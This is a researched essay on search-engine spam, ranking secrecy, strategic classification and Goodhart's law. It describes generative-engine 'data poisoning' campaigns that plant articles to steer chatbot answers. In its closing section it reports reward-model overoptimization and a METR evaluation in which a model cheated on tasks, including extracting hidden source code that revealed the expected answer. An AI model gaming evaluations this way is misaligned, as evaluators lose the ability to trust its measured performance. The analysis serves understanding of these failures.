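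The network's clearest trace in the AI answers is the phrase "one king and four queens". Many of the 1,185 placements the network had published for one bicycle brand used it to describe the market, with the client as king. When asked to rank road bikes, Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of its three answers. Gemini repeated it too, citing one of the network's articles, but Google's AI Overviews named an established competitor as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The engines also did fairly well when an official record existed. When asked whether a stock-advice firm among the clients was reliable, they mentioned its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers.

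### China's campaign and the network's response

Chinese law already required advertising to be identifiable, and a 2024 guide applied this to unlabelled online articles that promote products. On 30 April 2026, after the March broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a campaign against the misuse of AI. On 2 September it published a bulletin that classed malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Tang and colleagues note that these measures target individual vendors and articles, not the account networks behind them.

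After the broadcast, which had used ranked lists as its main evidence, the network changed its headlines, but the number of accounts publishing placements each month didn't fall. On the main Bilibili accounts, headlines that promised a ranking fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while headlines that asked a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%.

The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings all summer, but in the first days of September, 71 of its 80 new placements took other forms. Many were presented as corrections. They warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then explained the client's "real" position. The change coincided with the regulator's bulletin, but the researchers can't show that the bulletin caused it. Clients might instead have started ordering a different kind of article.

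### Google's rule and the lists that backfire

On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition of spam in its spam policies. The definition already covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its search systems, but Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that it had not mentioned AI before. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to make clear that the policies covered all of Google Search.

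The new wording doesn't define the boundary between ordinary GEO and manipulation. It also covers only Google's own search products, so a page that Google demotes may still appear in an answer from ChatGPT or Wenxin.

In one common gray-area tactic, a company publishes a list of the best products in its field on its own website and ranks itself first. Lily Ray, a search consultant, told the BBC early in 2026 that AI chatbots were much easier to trick than Google had been two or three years before. By the summer, she thought Google had begun to treat these lists differently. Her article *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* describes checking 100 queries for business software on three dates between April and June. Stacked Marketer's *AI Overviews may be favouring your competitors, and Customer Match goes auto-classified* reports that Google's AI Overviews cited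 self-ranking lists 323 times. In 224 of those cases (69%), they recommended other companies and left out the one that had written the list. For example, an answer about course software cited a list by Oasis LMS but recommended Kajabi and Thinkific, which were also on the list.

In October Ray reported a higher figure: across 100 business software queries, 83% of the Google AI answers that cited a self-ranking page left that page's brand out of the recommendation (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). The two sets of queries may have differed, so the rise from 69% is weak evidence of a trend. Ray also has a commercial interest. She runs one search consultancy and is a vice-president at another agency, and she spent much of 2026 working with companies that Google had demoted. A finding that a popular tactic backfires is good for that business,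 though it may still be correct.

Her figures also lack a comparison with companies that published no lists. Engines named the companies in 17% of the October answers that cited their lists, but a small software company might have appeared in even fewer answers if it had published nothing.

The result also doesn't prove that Google changed its rules. Suppose five small companies each publish a list with themselves first and the market leader second. The leader appears in all five lists, while each small company may appear only in its own. An engine that recommends brands mentioned by most of its sources will pick the leader, even if it has no rule against self-promotion. To get recommended, a small company needs praise on pages that seem to belong to other people, which is what the Chinese network sells.

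## Does keeping the ranking formula secret protect it?

Google rarely explains changes to how it ranks pages, so Lily Ray had to compare its answers to 100 queries to guess whether it had changed its treatment of self-ranking lists. In a 2008 post on the company's blog, Udi Manber, who then ran Google's search quality group, gave two reasons for this secrecy. Google didn't want competitors to copy its methods, and it thought publishing its formulas would make them easier to game. Manber conceded that secrecy is never the strongest form of security and said Google didn't rely on it alone, but he thought it prevented a lot of abuse.

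Google would have a reason to keep its formula secret even if secrecy didn't stop spam, so its preference for secrecy is weak evidence that secrecy works against spam. However, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) note in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that when retailers asked for more openness about the algorithm, Google became more secretive to prevent manipulation.

### What the weights are worth to a spammer

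Suppose a search engine adds up two signals, one with a weight of 0.8 and the other with a weight of 0.2. A spammer has a budget of effort, B, which he can spend on raising either signal. If he knows the weights, he spends it all on the heavier one. If he can't tell which is which, he picks one at random:

gain if he knows the weights = 0.8B

average gain if he doesn't = ½ × 0.8B + ½ × 0.2B = 0.5B

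Splitting the budget evenly also gives him 0.5B, without the gamble. Secrecy therefore reduces his gain by three-eighths, but only until he runs a test. He can learn the weights by spending a tenth of his budget on one signal and measuring how far his page moves. The test brings in 0.05B on average and the rest of the budget brings in 0.72B, for a total of 0.77B. If he runs a thousand sites, he can test on one and apply the result to the others, so he loses almost nothing.

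Real tests are noisier than this because pages move in the rankings for many reasons. The search company can also change the weights from time to time, so the spammer has to test again. But if weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gave searchers the best results, any other weights will give worse ones. The company could get the same protection without secrecy by publishing equal weights of 0.5 and accepting the loss of accuracy.

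### How outsiders learn a hidden score

Some of the formula was never secret. Google's founders published PageRank before they founded the company, and search companies' patents describe many other methods. Patents are an unreliable guide to the formula, however, because a company can patent a method and never use it.

Optimizers also publish several test pages about an invented word, so that no other page competes, then change one feature at a time and watch how the order changes. In an early academic version of this test, Pringle, Allison and Dowe made artificial websites and used linear regression to work out how their features affected their scores on the search engine Infoseek. This was easier then because Infoseek displayed a numerical score beside each result. Search engines now show only the order of the results, which gives testers much less information.

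Testers can miss large changes, as they did for more than a year after Google changed how it handled nofollow links. They had more success with the Florida update of 2003, which they studied by adding a nonsense word to their queries with a minus sign in front to exclude it. The trick still had some effect in 2005, when *An Analysis of Factors Used in Search Engine Ranking* (Bifet, Castillo and colleagues) reported that Google ranked pages differently for "adversarial" and "adversarial -lairasrevda".

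Bifet and colleagues also tried to recover Google's formula by fitting a model to its results. They chose 48 queries in four groups: artists, US states, strings of statistical terms, and phrases that attract spam, such as "cheap software". For each query they downloaded up to 100 results and measured 22 features of each page, including its length, its similarity to the query, its toolbar PageRank and the number of links to it that Google reported.

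They couldn't see Google's scores, so they worked with pairs of pages. Write u and v for the lists of features of two pages, and w for the unknown list of weights. If the score is a weighted sum, then:

v ranks above u when w · (v − u) > 0

The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results. A program looks for the weights that put as many pairs as possible in Google's order. The researchers also tried decision trees and products of features, in case the formula wasn't a simple sum. In each group, they fitted the models on seven queries, tuned them on two and kept three for the final test. Random guessing would put 50% of pairs in the right order.

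| Queries | Strongest single feature | Pairs it ordered correctly, all queries | Pairs the best model ordered correctly, test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | Few words missing from an English dictionary | 59.4% | 63.7% |
| US states | Number of incoming links | 66.3% | 64.6% |
| Phrases that attract spam | Number of incoming links | 57.0% | 62.5% |
| Statistical terms | Similarity to the query | 69.7% | 67.5% |

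The best models ordered about 65% of pairs correctly, hardly better than the strongest single feature. Bifet and colleagues concluded that outsiders couldn't observe the features that mattered most, such as users' behavior, the age of links and Google's unrounded PageRank. Single features predicted the order least well on the queries where spammers had most to gain.

This is fairly good evidence that Google's secrecy worked in 2005, although the final test used only 12 queries. But a spammer only needs to know which changes will raise his page, not how to predict the whole order, and a fitted model can be wrong about those changes too. Among the queries that attract spam, having the search terms in the keywords or description tags predicted which page ranked higher in 55.1% of pairs, about the same as toolbar PageRank. Google says it never used the keywords tag for web ranking. Perhaps owners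 who filled in their tags also did other things that raised their pages' rank.

Search optimizers also shared their guesses about the formula. In 2005 the optimizer Rand Fishkin published a list of ranking factors with an importance score for each. Search Engine Roundtable's *The Search Engine Ranking Factors by SEOmoz* (2005) reproduced the list. He gave the title tag 4.57 out of 5, anchor text 4.46 and keywords in the text 4.38, and said that the scale reflected his personal opinions. A spammer who followed such a list would have known the main signals without running any tests, though nobody outside the search companies knew their importance to two decimal places.

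### The Yandex and Google leaks

In January 2023 someone posted online a large part of the source code of Yandex, Russia's biggest search company. Yandex confirmed that the code came from an internal repository but said it differed from the current version. Search optimizers soon found a list of 1,922 ranking factors in it. Well over half were labeled deprecated or unused. The rest included PageRank, the age of links, the match between query and text, and many measures of user behavior. Yandex combined its factors with machine-learned models, but the archive contained few trained models, so readers learned much more about which factors Yandex used than about their current weights.

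In March 2024, Google accidentally published internal documentation for part of its search system on a public code-sharing site, where it stayed until May. Optimizers obtained a copy and wrote about it that month. The documentation listed more than 14,000 attributes that Google could store about pages, sites, links and users, but not how they were weighted, and often not whether Google still used them for ranking. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine and warned against drawing conclusions from out-of-context, outdated or incomplete information.

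Both leaks left spammers in roughly the same position as the spammer who knew two signals but not their weights. They could ignore features that weren't on the lists, but they still had to test the thousands that were. The leaks were more useful for checking what the companies had told the public. For years, Google's staff had played down the idea that clicks affected rankings, but the leaked documentation contained several attributes for counting good and bad clicks.

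Spam levels after the leaks would be a poor measure of how much protection either company lost. Cheap AI-written text was spreading in early 2023 and could have caused any rise in spam on Yandex. Google's leak came less than three months after its new spam policies, so a change in spam that summer could reflect the policies, the leak or both. The effect of releasing toolbar PageRank is hard to judge for a similar reason.

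### What Google has to show its competitors

In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. In September 2025, as Fortune (2025) reports, he ordered Google to share some of its search data because access to Google's index would narrow the gap in scale between it and smaller search engines. The data included a "spam score" for each page.

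The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, sets out the terms. Companies that the order calls qualified competitors can get the following for every page in Google's index:

- an identifier, the page's address, and a note of which other pages Google considers duplicates
- the time Google first saw the address and the time it last crawled it
- the page's spam score and a label for the type of device

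They can also get the records of user behavior behind two of Google's models, GLUE and RankEmbed. The part of the order on user data exempts trade secrets such as algorithms and ranking signals.

Seeing the spam scores of his own pages would help a spammer work out the formula behind them. He could publish a thousand pages that differed in known ways and run a regression on their scores, as Pringle and colleagues did with Infoseek's scores. He would learn which features Google's detectors penalize, and roughly how much of each he could use without triggering them. He would have more to work with than Bifet and colleagues, who had only the order of the results.

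The judgment's terms are meant to keep the data away from such people. A competitor must accept a license that allows it to use the data only to serve its own users and forbids it to share or sell the data without permission. It must also meet security standards and agree to audits. At a hearing in October 2025, Google warned of "incentives for mischief" and asked that competitors prove their eligibility again every year. The plaintiffs called this "unnecessary red tape" and preferred audits. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta sided with Google because audits review past conduct and may find misuse only after the harm is done. The concern extended beyond spam to any misuse of the data by a company that qualified and then gave up its plan to compete.

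Competitors can also license Google's ranked results and show them to their own users, for at most 40% of their US queries in the first year. In principle, this would provide far more data for fitting a model than Bifet and colleagues had, since Google limited them to 1,000 requests a day. But the license covers only queries typed by people, not by programs, and Google may ask for the user information it needs to detect spam and abuse.

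Google asked the court to postpone the data sharing while it appealed. According to PC Gamer's *'People use Google because they want to, not because they’re forced to'*, it argued that even if it won, it could never recover trade secrets that competitors had already seen, and that sharing would put Americans' privacy at risk. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported on 22 May that Google had not yet been required to provide any data. The expert committee overseeing the details had not settled the license, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for choosing competitors. Google also wanted the appeals court to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI from the data sharing.

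The dispute was still going on in the autumn. Google filed its last written argument in the appeal on 19 October (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). It was also complaining to the trial court that the enforcers' proposed measures went beyond the original order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides had asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Until competitors have the scores, nobody can learn from this case whether the scores help spammers. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) argues that the data must be recent to be useful to competitors. Recent scores would also be the most useful to a spammer who stole them.

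### Designing a rule that people can know

A company can design a rule that still works when everybody knows it, instead of keeping the rule secret. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents would soon buy books they had no intention of reading. The paper models the problem as a game in which the scorer first publishes a rule, and then each person decides whether it is worth changing the features that the rule uses. The scorer wants to classify people by their original features, so it has to anticipate their response when it chooses the rule.

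Suppose a search engine scores each page and shows it on the first page of results if the score is high enough. Pages that would score above 50 without manipulation deserve to be there. A place is worth $2,000 to a site's owner and each extra point costs $100, so an owner will pay for fewer than 20 points. If the engine publishes a threshold of 50, the owners of pages that start between 30 and 50 will pay to get in. If it publishes a threshold of 70 instead, only pages that start above 50 will reach it, so the engine selects the right pages without keeping anything secret.

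Under this method, a deserving owner whose page scores 51 has to spend $1,900 to reach the threshold of 70 and get the place he should have had anyway. The engine also has to know what a point costs. If software halves the price from $100 to $50, pages scoring above 30 can reach 70, and the engine has to raise the threshold to 90. If spammers can buy points more cheaply than honest owners, no threshold separates the two groups properly.

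Hardt and colleagues proved that a program can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when the costs of gaming have a simple structure, as in this example, but that the problem is computationally intractable for costs in general. They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier even when gaming was modest and the costs were only roughly estimated. They call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and people can infer them from outcomes, but they accept that a scorer may need it in some cases.

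### When people have to guess the rule

In *Strategic Classification*, everyone knows the rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider a firm that designs its rule in this way but then keeps it secret, so that people have to estimate it from examples. They define a price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when people guess the rule − error rate when they know it

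A firm can make more mistakes by keeping its formula secret than by publishing it, because small errors in people's guesses can lead to much larger errors in its decisions. In the search example, suppose owners believe the threshold is 65 when it is really 70. Owners of pages scoring between 45 and 65 raise them to 65 and stop, while owners of pages between 65 and 70 do nothing because they think they are already safe. This five-point error makes the engine reject every deserving page between 50 and 70. If owners guess 75 instead, only those with pages between 50 and 55 give up, though many others spend more than they need to.

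Ghalme and colleagues measured the effect of secrecy using 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. Each simulated applicant saw some past applications and the lender's decisions, estimated the lender's rule and changed their features to fit it. When applicants saw only a few examples, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, it still lowered accuracy by about four points, because many applicants changed their features in the right direction but not by enough.

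The same group shows that secrecy can also help a firm. It hurt the lender here partly because the lender had raised its bar to offset gaming by applicants who knew the rule, then hid the rule, which left them unable to reach the bar. A firm that can predict how people will guess its rule can allow for those guesses, and Google can read the optimizers' forums to learn what they are guessing. Search also differs from lending because a page that drops in the rankings makes room for another, which may be just as good.

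Secrecy can do more harm when the rule keeps changing. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. They prove that, in the worst cases, a scorer that hides the current rule makes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as one that reveals it, or ten times as many if γ is 0.9. (In other cases the multiplier is the number of different starting points from which people can make themselves look the same.) Site owners often respond to old rules, as those who kept filling in keywords tags did, but the proof doesn't show how common the worst cases are.

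Uncertainty does deter some cheating. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) give an example in which an unqualified applicant can disguise himself as a qualified one by giving up three-quarters of what acceptance is worth to him. He does this if he knows the disguise will work, but not if he thinks it has only an even chance. The researchers also found cases where the scorer does best by revealing part of the rule, enough to help qualified people pass but not enough to help the others. They mention that a scorer could, for example, list the features it ignores. Google disclosed this kind of information in its 2009 post about the keywords tag, which gave spammers nothing they could use to raise a page's ranking.

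### Spreading effort over several tasks

Economists have a different argument for secrecy. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1830 that if candidates for the civil service didn't know which part of a subject the examiners would test, they would have to study all of it. Ederer and colleagues turned this into a model of an employee who has two tasks and finds one easier, but whose employer doesn't know which. If the employer publishes how much each task pays, the employee puts too much effort into the easier one. If the employer instead picks at random which task will pay more, and reveals the choice only afterward, a cautious employee works on both so he earns something either way.

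This benefit costs the employer money, because cautious people dislike the added risk and must be paid more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues proved that a published scheme is better if the employer already knows which task the employee finds easier, if the employee isn't cautious enough to spread his effort across both tasks, or if the employer has little need for both tasks to be done.

At least one of these often applies to search spam. A spammer with a thousand sites can bet on a different signal with each and rely on the average result, so he has little reason to fear risk. The owner of one camera shop can't spread his bets this way, so if he puts all his effort into one of the two signals, he gains either 0.8B or 0.2B, and he may lose his business if he gains only 0.2B. The risk that secrecy creates therefore hurts him more than the spammer.

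Bentham's candidate also learns something useful by studying the whole subject. Similarly, an honest shop owner who is unsure whether Google gives more weight to speed or clear descriptions may improve both, which helps his customers. But a spammer who is unsure whether words or links count more may stuff keywords and buy links, which takes more effort for each point he gains and still helps nobody.

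### Costs to honest sites, and to everyone who wants to check

Honest owners whose sites fall in the rankings often can't tell whether they broke a rule, lost to a better page or were wrongly flagged by a detector. Many pay an optimizer to guess. Ghalme and colleagues simulated similar guessing among loan applicants, who learned from the results of people they knew on Prosper's social network. One applicant would have got a loan if she had left her application alone. But nearly all of her contacts had been turned down, so she changed her details, and the lender rejected her. Applicants with few contacts tended to do worse, and a small shop with no search consultant is in a similar position.

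Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a search company treats other businesses fairly. When a competitor's site drops in the rankings, the company can say that it was fighting spam, and nobody else can see the score. SearchKing learned only from Google's admission in court that Google had lowered its score by hand. In 2019 the European Union tried a compromise, a regulation that required search engines to describe the main ranking factors and their relative importance. They did not have to reveal their algorithms, or any information that would clearly let people deceive consumers by manipulating results.

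Google publishes a description of what it wants to reward. It pays thousands of quality raters to judge search results, and it has put their full instructions online since 2015, after earlier versions leaked. The instructions run to more than 150 pages and explain how to judge whether a page achieves its purpose, whether its author has relevant experience or expertise, how reputable the site is, and whether a result meets the searcher's need. Google says the ratings don't directly change any page's position. Its engineers use them to compare versions of the ranking system.

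The guidelines disclose the goal but not the formula. A camera shop that follows them by testing its lenses and naming its reviewers becomes more useful, whether or not Google's programs detect the change. A spammer learns what a careful person would look for, but not which measurable features Google uses in place of that person's judgment. Google can also change those features without changing the guidelines, much as it fitted Panda to raters' opinions of quality. Publishing the goal still carries some risk, because some signs of quality are easy to fake. For example, a spammer can invent an expert reviewer, with a photograph and a career, in a few minutes.

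## What search spam shows about proxy metrics

A spammer can pass off an invented expert because search engines score signs of quality rather than quality itself. But a score can also stop matching what it is meant to measure when nobody is cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy metric can fail. Search has an example of each, though some fit badly.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

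A search company wants to show useful pages, but it can't observe a page's usefulness, so it picks pages that score high on a metric.

In regressional failure, the metric is the goal plus some noise:

M = G + noise

Pages with a high M tend to have high noise as well as high quality, so the winners are usually worse than their scores imply. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, then:

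expected G = average G + (M − average M) × variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of noise)

If page quality and the error in the score have equal variance, a page that scores 4 points above average is probably only 2 points better than average. The top-scoring page is still the best bet, and one can correct high scores by subtracting the expected error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, therefore calls this kind of failure the easiest to beat.

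The nearest example in search is the copyright notices and mailing list archives that scored too high in Google's 1998 experiments, since nobody had built them to fool a search engine. But their scores had huge errors, which are rare under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends critically on how often very large errors occur. Suppose 995 of 1,000 pages have scores within a point of their true quality, which runs from 0 to 10, and the other five score 50 points too high. Those five take the top places regardless of their quality. If they are ordinary pages, picking the top five is no better than picking at random, and if they are spam, it is worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the metric too far is useless, from a strong one, under which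 it does harm.

Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. In one version, the rule changes at some value a:

G = M + x if M is at most a, and G = M + y if M is above a

Keyword counts are an imperfect example of extremal failure, in which a metric that tracks a goal at ordinary values stops tracking it at extreme ones. A page that mentions "lens" five times is more likely to be about lenses than a page that mentions it once, but a page that repeats it forty times in a row is probably spam. The example is imperfect because extremal failure requires only selecting for high values, even if nobody reacts to the metric, whereas hardly anyone wrote "lens" forty times in a row until search engines rewarded it.

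In causal failure, the party using the metric breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal by its own action. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who places windmills using a model of wind speed and forgets that many windmills will change the wind. Buying a link raises a page's score without improving the page, but it doesn't fit this definition well because the buyer intervenes, not the search company. Nofollow fits better, because Google's own remedy made useful links stop counting along with the spam. Even so, Google was trying to make its metric more accurate, and may have succeeded overall.

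Adversarial failure comes from someone with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known version is the cobra effect, named after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The bounty changes what people want:

what the owner wants now = what the owner wanted before + M

The camera shop's owner used to want customers, and now he also wants PageRank. He creates the boosting pages in his link farm to get it, much as people in the story bred cobras to collect the bounty. The main difference is that the authorities in the story chose to offer a bounty, whereas search companies never meant to offer a reward for links.

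Most search spam belongs in this last category, which is a weakness of the scheme. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that it describes who causes a failure while the other categories describe statistics. Hidden text, Google bombs and planted Reddit comments all count as adversarial, but they need different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that adversaries work through the other three mechanisms, and it is more useful to ask which one a spammer is using. A keyword stuffer pushes word counts to an extreme where they no longer indicate relevance, and a search company can respond by capping them. A link buyer raises the metric without changing the page's quality, so the company has to work out why each link exists.

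### What changed when people made links for the ranking

On the early web, people mostly linked to a page because they thought their readers would want it. The number of links to a page was therefore evidence of its quality, although few people meant their links as votes. Amento, Terveen and colleagues (2003) found that features based on the number of incoming links correlated well with experts' judgments of quality. Upstill and colleagues found that the websites of Fortune 500 companies scored about one point higher on Google's toolbar, but that is better evidence that PageRank tracks size and fame than that it tracks quality. *Correlation of Expert and Search Engine Rankings* (2008) concluded that link-based measures missed some aspects of quality.

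One can divide a page's links into two parts:

links to a page = links from people who found it useful + links made for other reasons

People had always linked to pages for reasons other than the page's quality, such as friendship or a copyright notice that every page on a site linked to. Most of these reasons had little to do with how much the page's owner wanted visitors. Once Google ranked pages by links, owners who wanted visitors began buying links, and the number they bought depended on their budgets.

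The formula for regressional failure gives a rough idea of the damage. It treats a link score as the sum of a page's quality and an independent error. If the two have equal variance, a page whose link score is 10 points above average is probably 5 points better than average. If bought links raise the error's variance to nine times that of quality, a page with the same score is probably only 1 point better. If bad pages buy the most links, the error is no longer independent of quality, and a high link count can become evidence against a page.

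### Does a metric fail once people know about it?

At least four conditions could affect whether a metric stops working once it becomes known: whether people know the formula, whether a high score brings a reward, whether the signal is easy to fake, and whether people can see the effects of their actions. The table gives a rough judgment of each condition for six cases.

| Case | Formula | Reward | Cost of faking | Feedback | Gaming |
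|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tf-idf in library collections | Published | Slight | Low | Little | Slight |
| Keyword stuffing, 1990s | Mostly secret | High | Low | Place in the results | Heavy |
| Trade in links, 2000s | Partly published | High | Moderate | Toolbar score | Heavy |
| Comment spam after nofollow | Partly published | High | Almost none | Spammers hardly checked | Heavy |
| Invented hot dog ranking, 2026 | Secret | A news story | 20 minutes' work | AI answers within a day | Successful |
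| Hiding a regulator's penalty from AI answers | Secret | High | High | AI answers | Mostly unsuccessful |

People can game a metric without knowing its formula. Thomas Germain got chatbots to praise his hot dog eating without knowing how any of them chose their sources. Spammers do need some idea of which signals count, but they can usually guess. Publishing a formula doesn't always lead to gaming, either. Researchers published word-counting measures and used them for decades on collections whose authors had no reason to game them.

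Gaming a metric seems to require a reward, though it needn't be money. The people behind "miserable failure" wanted to embarrass a president. The best evidence comes from comparing parts of the web that faced the same search engines. In 2004 most pages in the commercial .biz domain were spam, while researchers found none in .edu. The comparison is imperfect because anyone could buy a .biz address but only colleges could get a .edu one, so spamming was also easier in .biz.

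Faking the signal also has to cost little compared with the reward. Google's founders expected cost to keep bought links under control, and it might have if a high ranking had stayed worth what it was in 1998. As Google grew, high rankings became worth more, and links that had been too expensive became a good investment. By contrast, the stock-advice firm in the Chinese study could buy favorable articles but couldn't edit the regulator's records, and most AI answers about its reliability mentioned the penalty.

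Feedback makes gaming more efficient, but people will game a metric without it. Comment spammers kept posting links despite nofollow, and optimizers kept sculpting PageRank after the technique had stopped working. Both groups wasted their effort, so feedback affects whether gaming keeps succeeding more than whether people try it. Feedback did seem to help Germain, who adjusted his article after seeing the chatbots' answers.

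A metric is therefore vulnerable to gaming when a high score is worth more than the effort and expense of faking it, and enough people know roughly what the metric counts. We can't tell from these cases how often that happens, because they come mostly from a history of successful spam, and people rarely write about metrics that could have been gamed but weren't.

### When optimization makes results better

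Search companies tend to describe manipulation as harmful to searchers. Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, disagree, and their argument covers even effort that does nothing to improve a page. In their model, two sites compete for the top unpaid place, and the engine scores each one as follows:

score = quality + α × optimization effort + noise

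Here α is how strongly effort affects the score. Each site chooses its effort based on what a visitor is worth to it. If the better site also earns more per visitor, it tries harder, and its extra effort corrects some of the engine's mistakes. If the worse site earns more per visitor, its extra effort adds to those mistakes.

Suppose the better site's quality is half a point higher, each site's noise is spread evenly over a range of 2 points, and α is 1. Without optimization, the better site comes first 72% of the time. With optimization, Berman and Katona's formula gives 82% if first place is worth 2 to the better site and 1 to the other. If those values are reversed, it gives 50%, which is no better than chance.

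J.C. Penney's bought links had some of both effects. The store sells dresses, so many people who searched for "dresses" may have been happy with the result. Its ranking above Samsonite in searches for Samsonite's own luggage is harder to defend.

Berman and Katona also consider the case where the search engine sells advertisements. A searcher who finds a poor site in the top unpaid place goes back and clicks on the better site's advertisement. The poor site therefore gains nothing from coming first, while the better site would like that place so that it can stop paying for clicks. As a result, if both sites can afford advertisements, optimization favors the better one, even if the worse one earns more per visitor. The search company loses advertising revenue, so it has a financial reason to oppose optimization, separate from protecting searchers.

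This stronger result assumes that searchers recognize quality when they see it and don't mind looking further. That is reasonable when they are buying shoes, but much less so when they want medical advice or come across a fake antivirus program. It is least plausible for AI-written answers, whose readers may never visit the sites. The model also has only two sites and one round, so spammers can't adapt or multiply. Still, it shows that manipulation can be harmless or even helpful where good businesses have the most to gain from visitors. Berman and Katona suggest that search engines might tolerate more manipulation for queries where they measure quality badly.

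Other responses to a metric improve the thing it measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying raises both scores, while an hour of cheating raises only one. The teacher can choose weights that make studying the student's best option if:

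(test points from studying ÷ test points from cheating) + (homework points from studying ÷ homework points from copying) ≥ 1

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of the student's test and homework scores, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3 points to just one. Matching an hour of studying would then take 1.33 hours of cheating and copying, so some choice of weights will make him study. If points rise in proportion to hours, equal weights work, because an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. But if cheating and copying each bring 5 points an hour, he can match both scores with 0.4 hours of each and have 12 minutes left over, so no choice of weights will make him study.

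A search engine can use the same idea. If the camera shop's owner writes a better lens guide, he may earn links and keep readers on the page, while bought links and fake clicks each raise only one of those signals. An engine that counts both signals can make the guide his best investment, as long as the fakes aren't too cheap. When software makes them cheaper, changing the weights on the two signals eventually stops working, and the engine has to find another signal or make faking riskier. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers only rules under which a stronger signal never lowers the score, so it doesn't rule out penalties like Penguin.

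They also assume that people know the rule and how each action affects their score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies the same problem for people who may know neither, which is closer to a shop owner's situation with Google.

### Why links still carry information

Spammers have attacked link-based ranking for more than 25 years, and search companies still seem to find links useful. Google wouldn't need SpamBrain to cancel the effect of bought links if links no longer counted, and PageRank was among the ranking factors in Yandex's leaked code.

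One reason is that spammers can add links but can't remove the ones that other people make for their readers, so spam dilutes the evidence without erasing it. In the 2005 attempt to recover Google's formula, link counts predicted the order of results less well for phrases that attract spam than for US states, but they were still the strongest single feature for those phrases. This finding measures agreement with Google's ranking, not the quality of the results.

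Search companies can also ignore links they suspect are fake, so only the fakes they miss add noise. They can shift weight from links that anyone can make to links that are hard to get, such as those from trusted pages.

This discards honest links along with bad ones, makes it harder for new sites to get noticed, and means the search company has to keep paying for detection. The studies that compared links directly with quality or fame are about twenty years old, so it isn't clear how well link counts still predict quality. But they seem to have lost only part of their predictive value, which fits Goodhart's own wording but not the later slogan.

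### The comparison with AI training

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often cite Goodhart's law. Developers can't write a formula for a good answer, so they train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train a language model to produce answers that get high scores from it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this goes too far. Human judgments were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimized answers against the small ones, and checked the results with the large one. The "true" score rose at first and then fell. When they had a language model write many answers and kept the one the small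 reward model liked best, the true score followed this curve:

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this α is unrelated to Berman and Katona's). The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone by d = α/β. The score held up better with larger reward models. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure, because the answers had moved outside the range of the reward model's training data.

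Those were GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues thought them too weak for adversarial strategies. More recent models do find ways around a hidden scorer. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating:

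| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Similarly, Google can punish bought links, ignore them or fail to catch them, and a site's rank can depend just as heavily on which it does.

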